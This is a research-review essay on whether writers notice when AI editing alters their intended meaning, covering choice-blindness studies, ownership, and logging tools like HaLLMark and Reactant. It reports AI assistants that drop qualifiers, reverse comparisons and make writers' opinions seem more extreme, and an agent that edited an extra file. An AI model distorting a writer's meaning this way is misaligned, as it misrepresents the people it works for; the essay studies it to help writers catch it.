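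Unlike the participants in all these experiments, writers using AI know that the AI has changed their text, because they asked it to, so they have a reason to look for changes. They have usually also written a draft, which should be easier to remember than a mark on a scale. But a full rewrite may contain dozens of changes, most of which the writer wants.

### Did people miss the swaps, or just not mention them?

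Some people in these experiments noticed more than they said. Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who reported none during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu treats whether people noticed as unimportant for training AI, since a wrong label does the same damage either way. But it matters to writers, who can still fix a change they have noticed.

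*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that people often notice a swap but don't mention it. The researchers asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs, such as landscapes, and swapped eight of the choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, the total rose to 92%. Of the ten people who had reported nothing during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more when a swapped picture appeared than when their real choice did, even if they didn't report the swap.

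They may have noticed fewer than 92% of the swaps as they happened, since someone who remembers both the picture they chose and the picture they saw might not work out the mismatch until asked. A person's pupils may also widen in surprise without the person knowing what surprised them. But 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers explained them, so much of the silence was probably due to politeness or confusion about the task. In a second experiment, 23 participants had more trouble with faces and didn't report 26% of the face swaps either during the task or afterwards.

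People who are asked to look for swaps have few reasons to keep quiet about the ones they notice. Gabriel Vogel's *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and could press a button to say they had preferred the other one. Participants missed 58% of the swaps when they had no warning, but only 24% when they were told that swaps would occur and instructed to find them.

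This supports premise 4, that people who read less critically miss more, although the participants were looking at faces rather than reading. It also suggests that some choice blindness is a real failure to notice, because people missed about a quarter of the swaps while trying to catch them.

### Are people easier on their own words?

The best evidence for premise 3, that people are less critical of text they take to be their own, comes from *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016). In the study, 237 people solved five logic puzzles and wrote a short argument for each answer. They then saw the puzzles again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one puzzle, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's.

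About 47% of people didn't notice that an argument presented as someone else's was their own. Of these people, 56% rejected the argument, which they had written a few minutes earlier, and a second experiment found 58%. They were also fairly good at choosing which arguments to reject, turning down 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones. People can evidently find faults in their own reasoning that they missed while writing it, once they think it is someone else's.

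But the trick made participants think both that the argument came from a stranger and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues attribute the closer scrutiny mainly to the disagreement. In their account, people are less critical of any argument whose conclusion they share, even when someone else wrote it. So a writer who knows that an AI wrote a paragraph may still read it uncritically if they agree with its conclusion.

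This would make some changes harder to see than others. An essay that now supports the opposite side should prompt a careful reading. But when Claude reversed a comparison in the essay on self-driving cars, the essay still reached the student's own verdict, so the student might not examine the reason given, whoever they thought had written it.

Trust in the source could also make a change harder to see. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between faces, and the face they had chosen was sometimes swapped for another. A fake error message interrupted the task, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. On the next swap, 44% of the participants who had watched him struggle reported the wrong face, compared with 11% of those who had watched him fix the problem confidently. The groups had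 been about equally likely to report a swap before his visit. The effect may be brief, since the difference was no longer statistically significant by the last swap, but it had nothing to do with ownership. A writer who thinks of an AI as a reliable copy editor may likewise not expect it to change a claim, and may read its work quickly even if the text doesn't feel like their own.

A close analogy gives premise 3 some support, but that evidence is about who people think produced an argument. Premise 2 is most plausible when it is about a feeling of ownership. The argument is valid only if "their own" means the same thing in both premises, but a writer can feel that a text is theirs while knowing that an AI wrote most of it.

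### Writers who care may read more closely

People who feel more ownership of a text may even be better at noticing when its meaning has changed. Writers who guided the work tend to feel more ownership, and they are also more likely to have decided what they mean and to remember it.

A few results suggest that involvement helps people notice changes. Hall and colleagues found that people with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to detect a change. In the first puzzle experiment, 64% of those who had solved the swapped puzzle correctly said they noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. Those who solved it had perhaps thought harder about it.

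Having more at stake doesn't seem to be enough to make people notice a change. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) found that self-relevance did not moderate choice blindness in adolescents and children. Grassi and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to report a change when they thought correct answers would improve their chance of entering a prize draw. Caring about the outcome may help only if it leads people to think harder about what they want.

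Even if ownership makes people check less often, the writers with the strongest sense of it could still notice more. For a writer who had settled what they meant and is working from memory:

chance of noticing = chance of remembering the meaning × chance of comparing it with the text, if remembered

Evidence that attached writers check the text less wouldn't show that they miss more changes, because they may also remember better what they meant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attached writer remembers what they meant 90% of the time and then compares it with the text half the time. They notice 45% of the changes (.9 × .5). A detached writer who remembers 60% of the time and compares 70% of the time notices 42% (.6 × .7). Researchers would have to count the changes that each kind of writer finds.

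None of the experiments described so far compares writers' ownership ratings with whether they notice altered content. The conclusion that feeling like the author makes changes harder to notice therefore rests on combining results from different people doing different tasks.

Researchers could test this by planting changes in writers' own texts, as proposed earlier, and asking the writers to rate their sense of ownership. To learn whether ownership itself makes the difference, they would also have to raise it without giving writers more practice or more knowledge of the text. That is difficult because most ways of raising ownership have people contribute more. Even Joshi and Vogel's tedious slider led people to write longer prompts.

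### Losing a meaning and revising one

A changed text doesn't always mean the writer has lost something. If the café volunteer notices that the trial period is gone, decides a permanent closure makes more sense and sends the message, she has revised her view. If she doesn't notice, and would have put "until spring" back if she had, the message has lost part of her meaning. She could send the same sentence in both cases and be equally satisfied with it.

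The AI's version may also be closer than her draft to what she meant. She may have already decided on a permanent closure and written "try" only to be polite. In that case, comparing the two texts would show a change in meaning, even though the new sentence expresses her decision better.

One way to tell these cases apart is to show writers both versions later and ask which one they mean. If they choose the original and are surprised by the change, they probably missed it. If they choose the new version, the answer is harder to interpret, because missing a swap can change what people prefer. In Gabriel Vogel's experiment, when people who had missed a swap saw the same pair of faces again, they were more likely to pick the one they had wrongly been told they liked.

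Beliefs can change in this way too, apparently even without deception. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, by Olson, Artenie and colleagues, 145 students answered questions about avoiding unpleasant experiences even when they might be useful. Some students then explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80% of them didn't notice. Others explained similarly altered answers that they knew were hypothetical. A week later, both groups expressed less avoidance than before on those questions, but not on other questions from the same scale.

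The researchers found no large difference between the two groups. They suggest that believing an answer is one's own can change a person's mind, and so can explaining an answer, whether or not the person thinks it is theirs. A columnist might therefore come to believe an argument after defending it in a few interviews, even if she knows that an AI supplied it.

People often absorb opinions from friends and newspapers without noticing, and those opinions are still theirs. A writer can therefore revise a view without being aware of the change as it happens. It is more reasonable to require that they either knew about the change when they accepted it, or learned of it later, considered the reasons for both versions and kept the new one. If the volunteer finds out a month later and prefers the permanent closure, that is now her view. But the other volunteers will have spent the month planning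 around a decision she hadn't made when she sent the message.

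## What helps writers keep track of what the AI changed?

Some tools record who wrote what, some slow writers down before they accept a change, and others make it easier to credit the AI. Researchers have usually tested each tool on only one or two of the four judgements, and no study in the table tested whether a tool helps people remember where their ideas came from.

| Remedy | People tested | Judgement it bears on | Main result |
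|---|---|---|---|
| A log that colours the AI's text | 13 writers | Declared authorship | More comfortable publishing under their own name; expected to find it easier to report AI use |
| Comments in place of rewriting | 22 students | Psychological ownership | Felt more ownership and control |
| Tracked changes with help checking facts | 35 people | Noticing, but of false facts | Rejected more false suggestions |
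| A written reason for each decision | 129 students | Noticing, but of poor advice | Accepted fewer flawed suggestions |
| Stating one's opinion before the AI writes | 1,501 writers | Noticing changed meaning | Rarely edited the AI's version, with no comparison group |
| A menu of possible authors | 96 people | Declared authorship | Credited the AI far more often than people in an earlier experiment with a blank field |

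### Records kept during writing

Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023), in *The HaLLMark Effect*, describe a text editor that records where its text came from. HaLLMark saves each prompt and GPT-4's reply, and shows pasted AI text in orange. Writers can mark a passage green if the AI influenced it but did not write it. A pie chart shows how much of the text is in each category, and pointing at a prompt on a timeline highlights the words that came from it.

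Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor with a chatbot. The AI's wording made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the others. The writers sent about as many prompts in both, so they seem to have copied less or rewritten more in HaLLMark. One said HaLLMark's colour "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

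The writers were also more comfortable publishing the story they wrote with HaLLMark under their own name (4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.39 for the plain editor). Hoque and colleagues call this ownership, but the question is closer to declared authorship, and the difference is uncertain with so few people. The difference was clearer when the writers rated how helpful each editor would be for telling publishers and readers about AI use (6.31 for HaLLMark and 3.14 for the plain editor). These ratings are expectations, since nobody submitted a story to a publisher.

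HaLLMark's colours don't always show that an idea came from the AI. When a writer rewords orange text, the editor removes the colour and counts the new words as the writer's, unless the writer marks them green. Zindulka and colleagues found that people were worst at remembering an idea's source in this kind of mixed work. The saved prompts and replies would still show where the idea came from, but the writer would have to think to check them.

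Colour also shows who supplied the words without showing what they replaced. The job applicant whose assistant wrote "I look forward to starting in March" would see that sentence in orange, but she would need her earlier draft to discover that it had replaced a warning about her availability.

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a tool that also saves the earlier wording. The writer types a short instruction beside a passage, an AI agent carries it out, and the software stores the instruction with the text from before and after the edit. The writer can later click on a word to see which instruction introduced it and what the passage said before. One researcher used this history to trace a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student. The cause was a vague instruction, which had also led the AI to change another file.

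This kind of record could help writers remember who wrote what and notice changes in meaning, but the evidence is limited to the experiences of three researchers who used Reactant for more than four months. The software checks that the recorded edits match the saved versions. It doesn't check whether the AI interpreted the request correctly or kept the meaning, so the writer still has to compare the versions.

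Edit histories can at least make that comparison easier. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested a history built from keystrokes, first with 14 writers and then with 11 more. Writers could click on a passage to see only the edits made there, and one discovered their own change from "The snack" to "My snack". The study doesn't show whether people would find an AI's changes as easily as their own.

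### Disclosing AI use from memory or from a record

The University of Bayreuth advises documenting AI use during the work, whereas rules that ask for disclosure afterwards rely on memory. Suppose a student has written up ten of an AI's ideas and has to list them a week later. A student who remembers as well as people did in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues will list about four, so a missing idea is weak evidence of dishonesty.

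Disclosure rules differ in how much they rely on writers' memory. In 2023, Hoque and colleagues reviewed the policies of several publishers and professional bodies. The computing society ACM asked authors to list the prompts behind extensive AI-generated text, which they could copy from a saved chat. The Association for Computational Linguistics asked authors to acknowledge new ideas from an AI, which are much harder to reconstruct. Policies have changed since then. Xiao cites Elsevier's journal policy, updated in June 2026, which requires authors to disclose substantive AI use. Publishers with such a rule can still collect the disclosure at the end, but they should tell writers at the beginning to keep a record.

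Some teachers already require such records, and some products create them. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a report that instructors in Australia have students keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words on why they used or rejected each AI output. Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports, and can replay the writing session.

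Making it easier to credit the AI is a separate problem. A menu that includes "AI" probably helps, judging by the experiments of Draxler and colleagues. A contribution statement can give more detail by describing what each contributor did. Many journals use CRediT, a standard list with separate roles for having the idea, writing the first draft, and editing. But *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out that CRediT was designed for people. A version for AI would also have to distinguish a spelling correction from a new argument.

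### Comments in place of rewriting

An AI can also leave the wording to the writer. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for students to get AI help in Microsoft Word. In one, a chatbot replied in a side panel, and students could paste its text into the document. In the other, the AI attached short comments to particular passages, about 14 per task, and students decided what to do about each.

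Twenty-two students revised four sample essays from a US college admissions test, with eight minutes for each. When they worked on grammar, word choice and style, they changed 6.8% of the text using comments and 22.5% using the chatbot. The difference disappeared when they worked on structure and argument. One student said of pasting in the chatbot's whole essay, "I would read it over, like, yeah that looks good to me."

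With comments, students agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision (an average of 4.0, compared with 2.3) and that they were in control (4.1, compared with 3.5). They were also more inclined to say they should be named as the essay's reviewer. This fits their behavior, since they pasted in far less of the AI's text. But the comments took more effort, raising the average mental demand score on a standard workload questionnaire from 51.8 to 80.7.

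Lou and colleagues did not measure whether students noticed changed meaning. Strangers wrote the essays, so the students had no intended meaning of their own that could be lost.

### Tracked changes are easy to approve

Tracked changes show the old and new wording together, so writers don't have to find the differences, but they may still not think about the changes. *TreeWriter* (2026) reports a study of a writing tool. One participant said highlighted changes saved time when comparing versions, but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

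In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), 35 people customised sales emails for a fictional travel agency in InkSync, an editor that marks the words each AI suggestion would delete or insert. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to include false claims in some of its suggestions. Participants rejected 23.4% of the false suggestions when the editor only marked the edits, and 43.5% when it also warned them that a suggestion contained new information and offered web searches for checking it. Participants then audited emails edited with this help, with all the AI's text highlighted. This raised the share of false suggestions that someone rejected or caught to 73%.

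General warnings about a biased assistant failed in the opinion-writing experiments. InkSync's warnings may have worked better because each one addressed a particular claim and came with a way to check it. The 23.4% figure isn't a good estimate of how often writers would catch a change to their own meaning, because the participants could see the new claims but often didn't know they were false. A writer who sees "often" changed to "always" can judge the change without a web search if they are clear about which one they meant.

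Tao and colleagues tested whether having to explain each decision makes people think more carefully before accepting AI suggestions. Students in a data science course wrote short proposals and each received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented research. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a reason for each decision. Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86%, compared with 81%), so the requirement didn't just make them reluctant to accept suggestions.

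Deciding on each suggestion separately may not help much unless writers also give reasons. About 31% of the students who made separate decisions accepted all eight suggestions, as did 32% of a third group, who had a single "accept all" option. Many of the written reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable", and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they rejected. The experiment is about spotting bad advice rather than changed meaning, but the students were revising their own work, and the small added step of writing reasons made them noticeably more selective.

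### Stating the point first

A writer who decides what they mean before asking AI for help has something to check the result against. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which every writer set out their views first. In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

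Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs. Readers who didn't know an AI was involved rated the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme.

So stating an opinion first doesn't guarantee that people will correct the AI's version. It may still help, but we can't tell from this experiment because it had no group that skipped this step. In some cases the AI's version may also have been more accurate, since a person with a strong opinion can write a mild paragraph about it. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

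Giving the AI a full draft seems to limit how much it changes readers' impressions. Averaged over 20 scales, those impressions shifted by about 5 or 6 points when the model had the writer's paragraph, and by 10.5 when it had only a rating. Writing first may also help people feel that the result is theirs, as one participant said in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing to others who need mental health support.

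In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it, and the researchers conclude that ignorance of this tendency probably doesn't explain the preference. But writers can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not see where it has done so in their own paragraph.

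A more specific check might work better. Kaliutau's checklist, which made AI judges much better at rejecting altered passages, covers negation, cause, frequency, scope and the difference between "possible" and "necessary". The café volunteer could write a much shorter list before asking for help: close on Mondays, as a trial, until spring. The sentence "Closing on Mondays will put the café on a firmer footing" includes only the first of these points. Nobody has tested this method on writers, and it could make them too strict. With the checklist, one of the AI judges rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was a new heading.

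Developers could also try to prevent the changes. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several versions and picking the one that seemed closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's text less often (48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%), perhaps because the selected versions also made them seem less clear and confident. A company that relies on user preferences would therefore have little reason to adopt this fix.

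### More ownership can mean fewer clues

A feature that makes text feel more like the writer's own could also make it harder to keep track of the AI's part. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, style matching increased writers' sense of ownership of their cover letters. But many participants in the memory experiment thought differences in style could help them recognise the AI's sentences, and style matching would remove that clue. It might also make a changed claim easier to miss. No experiment has tested either effect.

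Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their editor leaves no lasting record of which words came from the AI. They suggest faintly marking AI passages and adding a live meter that shows what percentage of the draft the AI wrote. The marks would be especially useful when the AI matches the writer's style, because the writer could no longer recognize its sentences by how they sound. The meter would do little to reveal changes in meaning, since turning "often" into "always" barely affects the percentage.

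On the other hand, ownership may bring responsibility and closer reading. The students who received comments reported more ownership and said they thought harder about each change. Their agreement that they were responsible for part of the text also rose from 3.0 to 4.0, but this was not statistically significant. However, they had to make the changes themselves, which probably produced both the attention and the ownership. Style matching can raise ownership without this work.

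Some writers feel in charge of their text but don't read the AI's suggestions carefully. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) were confident of their agency over the writing, but two described reading the first few suggestions in full, then pressing Tab before they had read the whole sentence, after agreeing with the earlier suggestions and beginning to trust the AI. These are interview accounts from a few people, and feeling in charge is not quite the same as ownership, but they suggest that designers should care about how a tool increases ownership. Having writers do more of the revising is more likely to help them notice changes than making the AI sound like them.

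### What a log costs the writer

Keeping a log by hand takes time. If the students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues had written 50 to 75 words about each of their eight suggestions, their logs would have been 400 to 600 words long, longer than their proposals, which averaged 359 words. Automatic logs are less work. The writers who tried HaLLMark did not report excessive mental effort, although their sessions were short.

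Being recorded can also be uncomfortable. Two of those writers thought HaLLMark could make people nervous about overusing AI. Another worried that readers would "nitpick" a completely transparent text, and a fourth did not want readers to reduce a story to the percentage its author had written. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) similarly warns that tools for auditing may invite undue scrutiny. It proposes records that draw attention to the writer's creative choices in cutting and reshaping the AI's text.

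Hoque and colleagues worry that publishers could use a tool like theirs to police writers. They let writers edit their own history, which gives writers control but makes the log weak evidence for anyone else. *Humanly* (2026) describes a platform designed more for proving how a text was written. It can turn a writing session into a sealed certificate, with a replay and an automatic check for unusual behaviour, for uses such as coursework and peer review. A replay could expose false starts and discarded opinions that the writer never meant to share. It could also miss AI help from outside the platform, such as an argument that a student gets from a chatbot on their phone and types in.

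A log that only has to help the writer can be much less intrusive. The writer needs the earlier draft, the request and the result to find out what the AI changed, and can keep all three private. A journal or university could ask for a statement based on that log and request the log itself only in a dispute. This would help honest writers who have forgotten what the AI did, though it wouldn't stop someone from lying.
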